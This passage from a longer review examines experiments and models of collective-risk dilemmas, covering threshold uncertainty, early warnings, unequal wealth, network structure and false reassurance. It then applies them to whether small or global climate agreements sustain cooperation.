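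The payoffs explain the difference. When the threshold is exactly 150 and the others have bought 149 chips, the last chip costs €1 and saves its buyer €15. The average saving is the same if the loss varies between €10 and €20. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip within that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the buyer, or €0.20 with the chip's ordinary return included. The chip is worth €2 to the group as a whole, but its buyer loses €0.80.

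A single contribution is unlikely to change the outcome, as in large, randomly formed groups, so individuals have little reason to contribute. The students were more generous than a purely self-interested player, who would buy nothing. Many bought all ten of their cheap chips, but this was not enough to bring their group into the range where contributions reduce the risk.

Barrett and Dannenberg later tried narrower ranges in an experiment summarised in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025). The second column below shows the same calculation for each range.

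| Chips needed | Return to the buyer of a €1 chip | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 for the last chip needed | 80% |

Groups began to succeed only when an expensive chip was worth more to its buyer than it cost. With these payoffs, the range of possible thresholds has to be narrower than about 16 chips. If the loss were twice as large, contributing would make sense over a range about twice as wide, so there is probably no general rule about how precisely people must know a threshold.

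### Early warnings

Scientists may be able to locate a dangerous threshold more precisely as the world approaches it. Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether a warning at that stage would come in time to help. Their experiment had 40 groups of six in Western Australia. Each player had $40 and could pay $0, $2 or $4 in each of ten rounds. If the group missed its threshold, every player lost 90 per cent of their remaining money. Players made proposals and pledges before the first and sixth rounds, and some groups received an unexpected warning just before the sixth.

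| What players knew about the threshold | Average paid by group | Groups that paid at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| $120 throughout | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 30% |
| $0 to $240, then $84 to $156 | $109 | 40% |
| $0 to $240, then $108 to $132 | $124 | 70% |

The less precise warning had little effect, but the precise one significantly raised contributions in the second half of the game. The increase in success from 30 to 70 per cent was not statistically significant, though ten groups per condition may have been too few to detect it.

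Hurlstone and colleagues worry that only a fifth of the groups with the precise warning paid $132, which would have guaranteed their safety for only $2 more per player than a fair share of $120. But individual players had little reason to contribute that much. When a group is close to $132 and its members have about $18 left each, contributing another dollar raises a player's expected earnings by only about 68 cents, before subtracting the dollar. Hurlstone and colleagues' model predicts that self-interested players would stop when the group total reached about $125, and the groups paid $124 on average. So even with a very good warning, players still have an incentive to leave it to others to remove the last part of the risk.

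Groups with no warning paid far more than the roughly $11 that self-interest predicts. They would have avoided disaster 42 per cent of the time on average, compared with almost never in Barrett and Dannenberg's game. Hurlstone and colleagues find this surprising because the range of uncertainty was wider in their game. One likely reason is that their range started at zero, so every dollar reduced the risk, whereas the first 100 chips in Barrett and Dannenberg's game did not.

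A warning can also show that the threshold is closer than people thought. Hurlstone, White and Newell studied this in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, with 750 people in 150 online groups of five. The rules were similar, and each player had 40 tokens. Some groups first learned that they needed between 50 and 150 tokens, then halfway through learned that the range was either 135 to 165 or 145 to 155.

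Both warnings sharply increased contributions. About 90 per cent of groups with the first warning and all groups with the second contributed at least 100 tokens, compared with 80 per cent of groups with no warning. But only 28 and 36 per cent, respectively, reached 150. Groups that knew from the start that they needed between 100 and 200 tokens did about as well, with 28 per cent reaching 150.

The limit on payments made a late recovery very difficult. Five players could pay at most 100 tokens in the last five rounds, so a group that had paid less than 50 by halfway could no longer reach 150. The limit may represent climate change fairly, since countries can cut emissions only so fast. It also means that the result depends on when the warning arrives as well as on how people respond.

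When groups knew the threshold exactly, all of them reached it at 100 tokens, but only 64 per cent did at 150. The cost-to-risk ratio helps to explain this. At the lower threshold, a player who contributes a fair share keeps 20 tokens, compared with 4 if nobody contributes. At the higher threshold, the player keeps only 10, so players gain less from success and have to trust each other with more of their money. Earlier experiments, in which groups nearly always succeeded when they knew the threshold, may have overstated the effect of certainty because success was fairly cheap.

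### Who pays when players start with different amounts

Groups can also succeed in a way many people would consider unfair. Vicens and colleagues gave the six members of some groups different endowments, ranging from €20 to €60, and kept the target at €120. Every group succeeded. The poorest players paid about 71 per cent of their money and the richest about 47 per cent.

Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues (2023), in *When Fairness Is Not Enough*, found a similar pattern in 60 groups of four, each with two players who had £20 and two who had £10. Each group needed to contribute £30 and faced a 50 per cent risk. The richer players contributed about 48 per cent of their money and the poorer players 62 per cent. Contributions did not differ significantly between players who had earned their endowments in an arithmetic task and those who had won them in a lottery.

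Before the game, participants thought on average that a rich player should pay 37.5 per cent of their money and a poor one about 40 per cent, which would raise only about £23. Four fifths of the groups still succeeded, largely because the poorer players paid much more than 40 per cent. They gave 68 per cent in successful groups and 40 per cent in failed ones, a much bigger difference than among the richer players.

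Part of this inequality may come from the payment options. Malthouse and colleagues let everyone pay £0, £0.75 or £1.50 per round. If all four players choose the middle amount every time, the group raises exactly the £30 it needs, with the poor paying 75 per cent of their money and the rich 37.5 per cent. In Vicens and colleagues' game, paying €2 each per round also reaches the target exactly, but takes all of the poorest player's money and a third of the richest player's. Equal payments are easy to coordinate on, and people may have settled on them without intending to exploit the poor. Offering payments proportional to wealth would be a better test.

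These results differ from the wealth models, where all cooperators pay the same fraction of their endowment and the rich contribute more often than the poor. Communication may help rich and poor players to agree. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues in which the software made three players pay the maximum for the first three rounds and three pay nothing. The players who had paid nothing were then richer, and they continued to pay much less. But groups succeeded far more often when players could make pledges, because the richer ones could promise to make up the difference. Differences in risk could be harder to overcome. Vicens and colleagues cite an experiment by Burton-Chellew and colleagues in which cooperation fell when the rich were in less danger than the poor. Cooperation also fell when Galrinho gave rich hubs a low risk.

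### Fishers facing a threshold

Most of these participants were students or online volunteers with little experience of managing a shared resource. *Cooperation in the face of thresholds, risk, and uncertainty* (Rocha, Schill and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with 256 fishers from four communities on Colombia's Caribbean coast. Groups of four shared a stock of 50 imaginary fish, earned money for each fish they caught, and could talk throughout. After six rounds, a quarter of the groups continued as before, while the others faced a climate event that would slow the stock's recovery whenever it fell below 28 fish. Between 20 and 27 fish, for example, the stock would grow by only one fish per round instead of ten. The event was certain for some groups, had a 50 per cent chance each round for others, and had an unknown chance between 10 and 90 per cent for the rest.

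The fishers caught less in all three cases than they would have without the threat, and the reduction was largest when the chance was 50 per cent. Groups that often reached agreements took a smaller share of the stock. Strict quotas seemed to work better than vague promises to fish less.

Rocha and colleagues say that this contradicts earlier findings that uncertainty destroys cooperation. The conflict is probably smaller than it looks, because the threshold was always at 28 fish and the fishers knew exactly where the danger would begin. *Sustaining local commons in the face of uncertain ecological thresholds* (2024), a group-level study of the same fishers, describes them as uncertain about whether a threshold exists. This is closer to Barrett and Dannenberg's uncertain loss, which did no harm either, than to their uncertain threshold. The fishers could also talk freely and played many rounds,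 and they had to limit their catch rather than pay into a fund. The experiment is good evidence that people who depend on a resource can respond sensibly to an uncertain danger, but it does not test whether they could cope with a threshold in an unknown place.

### One group at a time

The groups in these experiments could not affect one another. A student in a failing pair did not know whether the pair at the next computers was succeeding, so cooperation could not spread by copying between groups, as it does in many of the models. There were also no hubs. Members of the large groups of 20 in Wenzhou did not also belong to smaller groups, as a hub's neighbours do, where they might have learned to cooperate.

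The effect of group size is therefore useful evidence about one part of the network models, but it cannot show whether overlapping groups would help each other or fail together. Rocha and colleagues add that more realistic experiments will have to account for people's limited and uneven social ties. Experimenters have to connect the groups to find out whether a discouraged group recovers when its members see another group succeed.

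## Experiments that vary the network

No experiment appears to have compared the collective-risk dilemma on different networks. The experiment in *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms* comes close to the randomly mixed population assumed in the models. Each day for 28 days, its players joined a new random group of six, received 100 points each, and had to raise 300 points as a group. But it had no version with fixed partners or overlapping groups. The evidence on networks therefore comes from related games. Some have no threshold, others have no shared loss, and one has nearly the same payoffs as the collective-risk game but only three players.

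### Fixed neighbours

Suri and Watts (2010), in *Cooperation and contagion in web-based, networked public goods experiments*, tested whether the shape of a network affects giving in an ordinary public goods game. They placed 24 people on each of five networks, ranging from four separate groups of six to a random network. Everyone always had five neighbours, so the networks differed only in who was tied to whom. All of a player's neighbours were tied to each other in the separate groups, compared with fewer than one pair of neighbours in ten on the random network. Players received 10 points in each of ten rounds and chose how many to contribute. Every point contributed returned 0.4 points to the contributor and 0.4 to each neighbour.

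Contributions fell over the ten rounds in much the same way on all five networks, with no significant difference in any round. Suri and Watts ran only 23 of these games, between three and eight per network, and contributions varied considerably from game to game. They could have missed a small effect, but a large one seems unlikely. An earlier experiment by Cassar, with 18 players per network, found less cooperation on a ring with a few long ties than on a plain ring or a random network. Suri and Watts point out that the gap already existed in the first 20 of the 80 rounds, so it probably reflects how the groups happened to start.

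To find out why the network made no difference, the experimenters replaced four of the 24 players with computer-controlled ones that always gave everything or always gave nothing, without telling the other players. People gave more when they were next to a full contributor and less when they were next to a non-contributor, a pattern known as conditional cooperation. Ties between two neighbours made their contributions more alike. Clusters therefore reinforced both generosity and meanness, depending on how the neighbours behaved, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

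Generosity also did not spread beyond direct neighbours. When Suri and Watts placed the full contributors in adjacent pairs, people two steps away gave slightly less than people in the same positions gave in games without full contributors. People next to two full contributors gave less than those next to only one, perhaps because they saw an opportunity to free-ride.

A threshold could change these results. Suri and Watts expect influence to travel further in coordination games, where one player's change gives the neighbours a clear reason to change too. Members of a collective-risk group that is one contribution short have a similar reason to contribute, and whoever does may also bring another group closer to its threshold. But once a group is safe, its members are even more tempted to free-ride than in the ordinary game.

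Rand, Nowak and colleagues, in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (2014), found that fixed ties can sustain cooperation. Their players were arranged in a ring, and each either did nothing or gave up 10 points per neighbour to give every neighbour a larger benefit. In the first experiment, 109 students at Yale each had two neighbours, and the benefit to each neighbour was 60 points. Cooperation stayed high for 50 rounds when players kept their places, but declined when the experimenters shuffled the places every round.

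The second experiment, with 1,163 people online, tested a rule from evolutionary theory, under which cooperation will last only if the ratio of benefit to cost is greater than the number of neighbours. Rand and colleagues tried ratios of 2, 4 and 6 with two, four and six neighbours. On average, cooperation levelled off in the three combinations that satisfied the rule and continued to fall in the other six. Where the rule held, cooperators formed clusters, and defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators. Cooperation again declined when the players were shuffled, even at the same ratios.

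The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Suri and Watts compared several fixed networks with each other, while Rand and colleagues compared a fixed ring with constantly changing partners. The games also offered different rewards. In Suri and Watts's game, a player who contributed all 10 points had a net loss of 6 and gave the five neighbours a total of 20, a ratio of about 3.3 (2.67 according to Rand and colleagues). The rule requires a ratio above 5, so it correctly predicts that cooperation would decline on all five networks.

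The experiments also gave players different feedback. Rand and colleagues showed players what each neighbour had earned, which people need to know to copy the most successful, whereas Suri and Watts showed only what each neighbour had contributed. Seeing earnings was not enough to sustain cooperation, because cooperation also declined in Rand and colleagues' games when the ratio was too low. It is unclear whether seeing earnings was necessary, because Rand and colleagues did not repeat the favourable games with earnings hidden.

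The rule cannot apply directly to a collective-risk game, because the benefit of a contribution depends on how many others contribute. But Rand and colleagues mention a simpler way to understand the rule, which is that a cooperator needs only one cooperating neighbour to avoid losing money when the ratio exceeds the number of neighbours. In a collective-risk group, a cooperator needs M − 1 other cooperators. If people in a fixed network keep cooperating mainly because they don't lose money by it, a high threshold could make cooperation much more fragile than it was on these rings.

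### Do people copy whoever earns more?

Rand and colleagues tested a rule from a model in which players copy successful neighbours, but the rule's success does not show that people do this. The researchers acknowledge that people might produce the same pattern by cooperating whenever they can do so without a loss.

People sometimes try things that none of their neighbours are doing. If players only imitated their neighbours, a cooperator surrounded by cooperators would never switch. In the second experiment, these cooperators switched to defection 5 per cent of the time when the rule held and 14 per cent when it did not. Defectors surrounded by defectors switched to cooperation about 16 or 17 per cent of the time. Rand and colleagues report that Traulsen, Milinski and others had found very high rates of such switching in an earlier experiment on a lattice, where players with fixed partners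 cooperated no more than players whose partners were shuffled.

This experimenting could matter a great deal in a threshold game. If each member of a group of six defectors has a 16 per cent chance of trying cooperation in a given round, the group will reach a threshold of three cooperators in about 6 per cent of rounds. If the chance were only 1 per cent, the error rate in Santos and Pacheco's simulations, this would happen about once in 50,000 rounds. Real groups may therefore escape full defection more easily than simulated ones, although people would probably experiment less after seeing a few contributions wasted.

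The largest test of hubs gave little support to the idea that they spread cooperation. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues had 625 people play a Prisoner's Dilemma on a lattice, where each had four neighbours, and 604 others play on a network where each had 2 to 16. Cooperation did not last on either network. The payoffs satisfied Rand and colleagues' rule, so the result is also an exception to it. Rand and colleagues reply that there was only one run on each network and that the players were high-school students, who may have experimented more than adults.

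*Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) analysed the same data and found that a mix of self-interest and conformity to others' behaviour could explain the players' choices. In 2014, Grujić and colleagues compared several experiments on lattices and reported "payoff irrelevance", meaning that players responded to how many neighbours had cooperated but not to what those neighbours had earned.

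This is a serious problem for the simulations in which hubs lead because of their high total earnings. If people pay more attention to what their neighbours do than to what they earn, hubs may follow their neighbours instead, as in Manfredi and colleagues' simulations with conformity. The effect of unequal group sizes is less vulnerable to this problem because it depends on how often a contribution is decisive, but it still requires people to respond to payoffs in some way.

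### A few close partners in a large group

A network can also help by letting people respond to individual free riders. In a public goods game, withholding a contribution hurts everyone in the group, including those who contributed. In *Think global, act local* (2016), Hauser, Hendriks and colleagues therefore combined a large public goods game with separate dealings between pairs. The 646 participants played in groups of 17 to 60, averaging 39. In each of 20 rounds, everyone received 20 units and could contribute any number of them to a fund, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally. Players then decided, separately for each of their two fixed neighbours on a ring, whether to pay 6 units to give that neighbour 18.

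In half of the 16 sessions, players could see what their two neighbours had contributed to the fund before deciding how to treat them. Contributions in these sessions averaged 14.5 units and stayed nearly constant. In the sessions without this information, they averaged 8.8 units and fell by about a third of a unit per round.

Neighbours cooperated about as much overall in both versions, but players who could see contributions cooperated less with neighbours who had given less than they had, about 41 per cent of the time compared with 61 per cent when contributions were hidden. They did not treat generous neighbours significantly better. Low contributors responded only when both neighbours refused to cooperate, giving about 2 units more in the next round.

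This does not seem to have made contributing immediately profitable. In a group of 39, each unit contributed cost the player about 0.95 units. Hauser and colleagues estimate that it raised each neighbour's chance of cooperating by about 1.9 percentage points, which was worth only about 0.7 units from the two neighbours together. Players also returned each other's cooperation in later rounds, which may have made up the difference. Hauser and colleagues suggest that people wanted others to see them as cooperators.

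A second experiment extended the game to 1,000 people, with 500 in each version. Each player had one partner and played ten rounds. Players in both versions saw one other person's contribution, but it was their partner's in only one version. Giving again held steady in that version and fell in the other, so seeing a contribution was not enough to keep contributions stable unless players could also respond to it. The average difference between the versions was much smaller than in the first experiment, at about 1.5 units. Players took part in batches of four at different times, so they were not told the size of the fund during the game and could not see whether the group was succeeding.

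These findings may be useful for the collective-risk dilemma because one contribution in a large group is rarely decisive, and dealings with neighbours give people another reason to contribute. If Hauser and colleagues' first groups had needed to raise half of their endowments, as in the 2008 game, the average contribution would have been high enough when neighbours could see it and slightly too low when they could not. But a target would change behaviour. Players could stop contributing once the group was safe, or give up if it fell too far behind, and friendly relations with two neighbours might not prevent either. The neighbours also had a powerful sanction, since cooperation from both was worth 36 units per round, nearly twice what a player could put into the fund.

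### Seeing who has already paid

*Network Architecture, Salience and Coordination* (Choi, Gale and colleagues, 2008) reports the experiments that come closest to a collective-risk dilemma on a network. Groups of three had three periods to raise two tokens. Each player had one token and could contribute it in any period, but could not take it back. Everyone received two tokens if at least two players contributed; otherwise, any contribution was lost.

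Apart from the timing, these are the payoffs of the one-shot collective-risk game with N = 3, M = 2 and a cost-to-risk ratio of one half, though the players were trying to win a prize rather than avoid a loss. The network determined only who could see whose contributions. The 420 participants at Princeton and Berkeley each played 25 rounds on one network, with new partners every round.

| Who could see whom | Groups that reached the threshold | Groups with exactly two contributors |
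|---|---|---|
| Nobody saw anyone | 52% | 40% |
| A and B saw each other | 59% | 44% |
| B and C saw A | 64% | 46% |
| A saw B | 66% | 46% |
| A saw B, and B saw C | 70% | 57% |
| Everyone saw everyone | 70% | 51% |
| A saw B and C | 76% | 68% |

When players could not see each other's choices, they in effect chose at the same time. About 51 per cent contributed, very close to the theoretical equilibrium in which each player contributes with probability one half and half the groups succeed.

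Seeing others helps because it gives the player who is seen a reason to go first. If A can see B, B can contribute early, knowing that A will gain two tokens by adding the one still missing. Players tended to contribute early if others could see them and to wait if they could see others.

The best arrangement had one player watching the other two. If exactly one of them had contributed by the last period, the observer made the second contribution 89 per cent of the time. If neither or both had, the observer rarely contributed. Most failures occurred because the two observed players each waited for the other to go first. In 118 of the 575 games, neither had contributed by the last period, and only four of those groups succeeded.

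More information did not always help. When A could already see B, letting B see A lowered the success rate from 66 to 59 per cent, because each now had a reason to wait for the other. Groups in which everyone saw everyone did no better than groups in which A saw B and B saw C. When A saw B and B saw C, each player had a different role, with C usually contributing first, B often following, and A mostly taking advantage of them. When everyone was in the same position, it was harder to tell who should contribute, and all three contributed more often than necessary.

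The exact ranking is uncertain. Most of the networks had only three sessions, and full visibility had one. Choi and colleagues warn that their tests treat repeated games among the same people as independent. Berkeley students also coordinated less well than Princeton students when A saw B and B saw C. But the gap between no visibility and the best arrangement is large enough to be fairly convincing.

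In the 2008 game, six players in identical positions could all see one another's payments. Choi and colleagues' results suggest that giving players different positions might have helped, perhaps by letting some watch while others had to commit early. But it would be harder to get six players started than three, because with a threshold above two, the first few contributors must trust each other before anyone can make the final contribution, rather than the first having to persuade only one person to follow.

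People may also need to know what others know. In *Coordination and Common Knowledge on Communication Networks*, Korkmaz, Capra and colleagues (2018) asked 165 people whether to join a group project that paid off only if enough others joined. Each person unknowingly played with four computer-controlled partners on a circle, on a star around one central player, or in a group where everyone was tied to everyone else. Some could tell their neighbours whether they intended to join.

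These messages moved participation closer to the theoretical prediction, which in some cases was that nobody should join, so they did not always increase it. Without messages, the fully connected group did worst when the project needed at least three others, while the star did worst when the project needed only one. Anyone who stayed out of the project received none of its benefits, so nobody could free-ride. The experiment therefore provides evidence about the coordination problem in a collective-risk dilemma, but not about who will contribute once enough others have agreed to.

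### Wrong information and false reassurance

Coordination can fail even when everyone wants the same outcome and nobody has to pay for it. In *Local Signals, Global Stakes* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2025), networks of 10, 15 and 20 students tried to agree on which of two colours was correct. Each student received a private hint, correct for 60 per cent of them, and could see only their neighbours' current choices. Everyone earned 50 cents if the whole network chose the correct colour at the same moment within a time limit of 60 to 90 seconds, and nothing otherwise.

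Undergraduates succeeded in 82 per cent of rounds in networks of 10 and 70 per cent in networks of 15. In networks of 20, their success rate ranged from 5 per cent under the least favourable conditions to 45 per cent under the most favourable. High-school students succeeded in 26 per cent of rounds in networks of 10 and 21 per cent in networks of 15, so the difference between the two populations was larger than most effects of the network. Undergraduates changed their choices more often than high-school students and were less likely to settle on the wrong colour. When networks failed, about half the players had usually ended on the correct colour, which suggests that a few stubborn people did not cause the failures.

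Brocas and Carrillo conclude that agreement is harder when people have fewer neighbours and when wrong hints are concentrated in small clusters. However, having fewer neighbours significantly reduced success only among the high-school students, and concentrating the wrong hints did so only among the undergraduates.

This game fits a global threat better than the simulations do in one respect, because the whole network succeeds or fails together. But it requires complete agreement, like a collective-risk game in which M = N, so a single misinformed cluster can make everyone fail. With a lower threshold, such a cluster might do no harm if enough people elsewhere contributed.

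Networks can also weaken people's response to the danger itself. Shirado, Crawford and Christakis (2020), in *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain 'Danger' in network experiments*, placed 2,480 people in 108 networks of 10, 20, 40 or 60 people. Each network was either a clustered ring or random, and everyone had four neighbours. Players started with $2 and could pay $1 to evacuate at any time in the 75-second game. A disaster struck in half the games, and players who had stayed lost everything. Survivors earned another 10 cents for every other player who chose correctly. One person in each network knew in advance whether the disaster would come, and players could send their neighbours signals meaning "safe" or "danger".

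Among people who played alone without this knowledge, 43 per cent evacuated. People in networks evacuated less often when there was no disaster, which saved them money, but they generally also evacuated less often when there was one. Only the rings of 10 and 20 did about as well as isolated players in a disaster, and no network did better. Clustered ties had a significant advantage over random ones only in networks of 20.

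The signals explain much of this. Within ten seconds, about 40 per cent of players in networks of 20 were signalling that they were safe, even when a disaster was coming. Safe signals spread faster than danger signals, whether or not they were true, and each safe signal from a neighbour reduced a player's rate of evacuation by about 40 per cent. In disasters, players in these networks earned 47 cents on average, compared with the $2.90 each would have earned if everyone had evacuated.

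Shirado and colleagues tried several remedies with another 1,700 people. They let players continue to send signals after evacuating, made evacuations visible to neighbours, and gave some players more ties than others. Some of these changes increased evacuation in particular networks, but none made players respond significantly better to disasters than people who played alone.

This game has no common fund or target. A player who evacuates is safe whatever the others do, whereas a cooperator in a collective-risk group can contribute and still lose everything. The experiment therefore shows how ties affect people's judgement of a threat, and only indirectly how they affect contributions. That judgement can still affect whether people contribute. In the earlier example of randomly formed groups of six, cooperation needed a risk above about 29 per cent. If neighbours persuade each other that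 the risk is only 20 per cent, self-interested players will stop contributing even if it is actually 90 per cent. Unlike the people who stayed behind in Shirado and colleagues' game, they will also endanger those who believed the warning.

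## Many agreements, one atmosphere: applying the models to climate treaties

Santos and Pacheco conclude from their model that agreements between small groups may work better than world summits, especially on regional issues where the risk is high and the requirements are tough. Pacheco and colleagues go further and write that global institutions such as the United Nations do not improve the odds of solving the climate problem. In the models behind this advice, a group that reaches its success threshold is safe whatever happens elsewhere. In reality, no group is protected from emissions elsewhere, because everyone's emissions mix in one atmosphere.

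### Eight small agreements or one large one

Whether contributing is worthwhile depends heavily on who shares the loss, as the following calculation, which is not a published result, shows. Suppose there are 48 parties and at least 24 must contribute to avert the loss. Each party contributes with probability x, independently of the others, and must decide without knowing what they will do. Contributing is worthwhile if the probability of being decisive is greater than the cost-to-risk ratio, c/r.

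With one agreement for all 48, a government is decisive if exactly 23 of the other 47 contribute. The chance of this is

C(47, 23) · x^23 · (1 − x)^24

which is never higher than about 0.12, when 49 per cent contribute.

Suppose the parties form eight groups of six, where each group needs three contributors and suffers only its own loss. A party's chance of being decisive is then 10x²(1 − x)³, as in the earlier analysis, and peaks at 0.35 when 40 per cent contribute.

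Finally, keep the eight groups but let everyone lose if any group fails. A government's contribution then matters only if it completes its own group and all seven other groups succeed. If S(x) is the chance that a group of six has at least three contributors, the chance of being decisive is

10x²(1 − x)³ · S(x)^7

At x = 0.4, each group succeeds about 46 per cent of the time, so all seven other groups succeed together only 0.4 per cent of the time, and a contribution is decisive in about one case in 700. A contribution is most likely to be decisive when x is about 0.69. It then has a 0.142 chance of being decisive within its own group and a 0.563 chance that all seven others succeed, for an overall probability of 0.08.

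| Arrangement of the 48 parties | Highest chance of being decisive | Lowest workable risk at c = 0.1 | Tipping share at c/r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight groups, each with its own loss | 0.35 | 0.29 | 8% |
| One agreement that needs 24 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 40% |
| Eight groups, everyone loses if one fails | 0.08 | none | 58% |

When the contribution is a tenth of the endowment, the last arrangement cannot sustain cooperation even if disaster is certain. Small groups therefore go from the best arrangement to the worst when the loss is shared in this way.

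Assuming that one failing group causes catastrophe may be too strict, because the atmosphere responds to total emissions and a surplus in one region can make up for a shortfall in another. If only the total counts, a government is decisive when exactly 23 of the other 47 contribute, however the parties are grouped, and the peak probability of being decisive is again 0.12. If four of the eight groups are enough to avert catastrophe, the peak rises from 0.08 to about 0.10, although the world may then need only 12 contributors instead of 24. None of these versions gives small agreements a higher peak than a single summit.

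A shared loss also changes how to read group achievement. In groups of six with separate losses, c = 0.1 and r = 1, about 95 per cent of groups succeed at the lasting share, but all eight groups succeed together only about 69 per cent of the time. If the world needs every region to do its part, the average success rate overstates the chance of avoiding the loss.

### One outcome leaves nothing to copy

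A shared loss is an even bigger problem for players who copy whoever earns more. Copying spreads cooperation in the network models because a cooperator in a successful group earns more than a defector in a failed one. If all 48 parties succeed or fail together, nobody can make that comparison. A defector then always earns more than a cooperator, by exactly the amount the cooperator contributed, so copying favours defection.

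*Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (2024) makes this point about any public goods game in which one group contains the whole population. Even when contributing would raise a player's own payoff, everyone else gets the same benefit without making that contribution, so the contributor ends up behind. Refusing to contribute is then spiteful, because the player gives up a gain to keep others from having it too, but it still spreads through imitation. Wang and Su reach a similar conclusion for ordinary public goods games on networks, where players who imitate can see the benefit of cooperating only if the network separates them into different groups.

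The earlier result for groups of 48, where 53 per cent of players kept contributing at a risk of 1, depended on drawing each group from a vast population. Players could therefore compare groups that had avoided disaster with groups that had not. Governments cannot make this comparison because they have only one planet to observe. They could still cooperate by thinking about the consequences of their choices. The chances in the table would then matter, but the evidence from imitation models would be much less relevant.

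### Local reasons to contribute

Cutting emissions also brings local benefits, which can make cooperation much easier. If cleaner air returns 60 per cent of each contribution to the country that makes it, the net cost falls from 0.1 to 0.04 of the endowment, and the lowest risk at which a single agreement of 48 can work falls from 0.86 to 0.35. Even the eight groups that all have to succeed become workable at a risk of about 0.5. Defenders of small agreements might cite these benefits, but they don't favour small agreements over large ones, because a country gets its cleaner air whichever treaty it has signed.

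The argument is stronger when the benefit goes to the group. If each group of six could avert an otherwise certain regional loss with three contributors, the lasting share of contributors would be 74 per cent, or about 35 of the 48 parties. That would almost certainly also meet a worldwide target of 24 contributors. But regional losses that cutting emissions can avert are hard to find. Six countries can stop polluting a shared river or build sea walls together, but sea walls do not reduce emissions. Santos and Pacheco's advice to concentrate on regional issues therefore fits river pollution or fisheries better than the global climate.

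In *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*, Milinski and Innocenti tested whether losses that arrive sooner also encourage cooperation. They had 540 students in Nottingham play the 90 per cent version of the 2008 game, in pounds instead of euros. A third of the groups played the ordinary game. The others could suffer smaller losses after rounds 2, 4, 6 and 8 if they had fallen behind schedule. In one version each loss was £1 per player, and in the other the losses rose from £1 to £4, £8 and £16.

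Staying on schedule cost nothing extra, since every payment also counted towards the final target. Contributions rose before the intermediate deadlines but fell afterwards, and groups reached the final target no more often than without the extra losses. The larger losses may also have hurt groups by using up money that players needed for later contributions. In both versions the losses fell on the same six people who faced the final risk, so the experiment tests whether nearer dangers help a group, not whether separate regional dangers help the world.

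### Local and global sanctions

A small group may also be able to punish its own free riders. *A bottom-up institutional approach to cooperative governance of risky commons* (Vasconcelos, Santos and Pacheco, 2013) compares two ways of doing this. In the model, 100 players form random groups of four. Each player has an endowment of 1, a contribution costs 0.1, and each group needs three contributors. Some players are punishers, who contribute and also pay a tax of 0.03 to an institution that fines defectors 0.3 each.

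A local institution fines defectors within one group and requires a quarter of that group's members to be punishers, which here means one. The global institution fines defectors in every group but requires a quarter of the whole population, or 25 punishers. The table shows group achievement under each institution.

| Risk | Local institutions | Global institution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 56.6% | 0.05% |
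| 0.5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

The rows differ because the danger alone can sustain cooperation only when the risk is high enough. In groups of four that need three contributors, the chance of being decisive is at most 0.44, so at a cost of 0.1 the risk must be above about 0.23. The groups therefore hardly need an institution at a risk of 0.5, but they do need one at 0.2, where the global institution almost never gets started. If chance does produce 25 punishers, they soon replace the defectors, but then cooperators, who avoid the tax, start to replace the punishers. The institution loses its funding and defection returns.

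Local institutions avoid this all-or-nothing start. With these values and a risk of 0.2, punishers begin to earn more than defectors when they make up roughly 15 per cent of a population in which everyone else defects, because a defector in a random group of four then has a 39 per cent chance of meeting at least one punisher. The global institution offers punishers no advantage until they reach 25 per cent. A global institution that needed only 10 per cent would probably start more easily than the local ones, so the result depends partly on the decision to require the same percentage at both levels.

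It also has little to do with the size of the agreements. Both versions have groups of four with separate losses and differ only in who punishes. Pacheco and colleagues repeat the comparison in their review, but it does not support their broad statement about the United Nations. In the model, a global institution is slightly better than none. The model does show that enforcement is fragile when it depends on many supporters at once.

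Sanctions, at least, could still work when all groups face the same loss. A fine of 0.3 is worse than a contribution of 0.1 whether or not the catastrophe is averted, so a government that expects the fine has a reason to contribute even if it thinks the effort will fail. But a country can usually leave an agreement to avoid the fine, which players in the model cannot do, and a regional agreement has no direct power over countries that never joined.

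### Coalitions that overlap

Overlapping agreements might solve the copying problem by giving countries more to compare. In *Coalition-structured governance improves cooperation to provide public goods*, Vasconcelos, Hannam and colleagues (2020) modelled 100 players who can cooperate inside a coalition, free-ride inside one, or stay outside. Half of a coalition's benefit goes only to its members, and half goes to everyone. The parameter α determines how large a coalition can grow before its members form several overlapping ones. For example, 50 participants form a single coalition at α = 1 but several coalitions of about eight at α = 5.

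With only one coalition, cooperation always collapses among players who copy more successful players. Free riders receive the same benefit as cooperators but contribute less, so they do better even when a player who understood the game would find it worthwhile to contribute. With several overlapping coalitions, the mix of cooperators and free riders varies. Cooperators are more often in coalitions with more cooperators, so their average payoff begins to reflect the benefit of contributing. Participation and cooperation both rose as α increased, though cooperation occasionally collapsed before recovering.

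Vasconcelos and colleagues stress that small size alone does not produce this effect and decentralisation without overlap may not be enough. In the model, the effect also depends on players behaving the same way in every coalition and facing the same game in each. A government that cuts methane in one agreement and blocks progress in another would give its partners a much less useful example.

A more serious problem is that the model's payoff formulas give members the spillover only from their own coalitions. If every coalition's spillover reached everyone equally, as lower emissions do, it would raise all payoffs by the same amount and so would not affect the comparison between cooperators and free riders. The half that members keep would still reward cooperation. The model is therefore a good argument for overlapping coalitions that offer benefits such as shared technology, and a weaker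 one for coalitions that only make the climate safer.

### From small agreements to a large one

Small agreements may also prepare the way for a global one, as Vasconcelos and colleagues suggested in 2013. Karatayev, Vasconcelos and colleagues argue in *A well-timed shift from local to global agreements accelerates climate change mitigation* that local agreements are more likely to succeed while committed countries are rare, but may slow the global spread of mitigation if they last too long.

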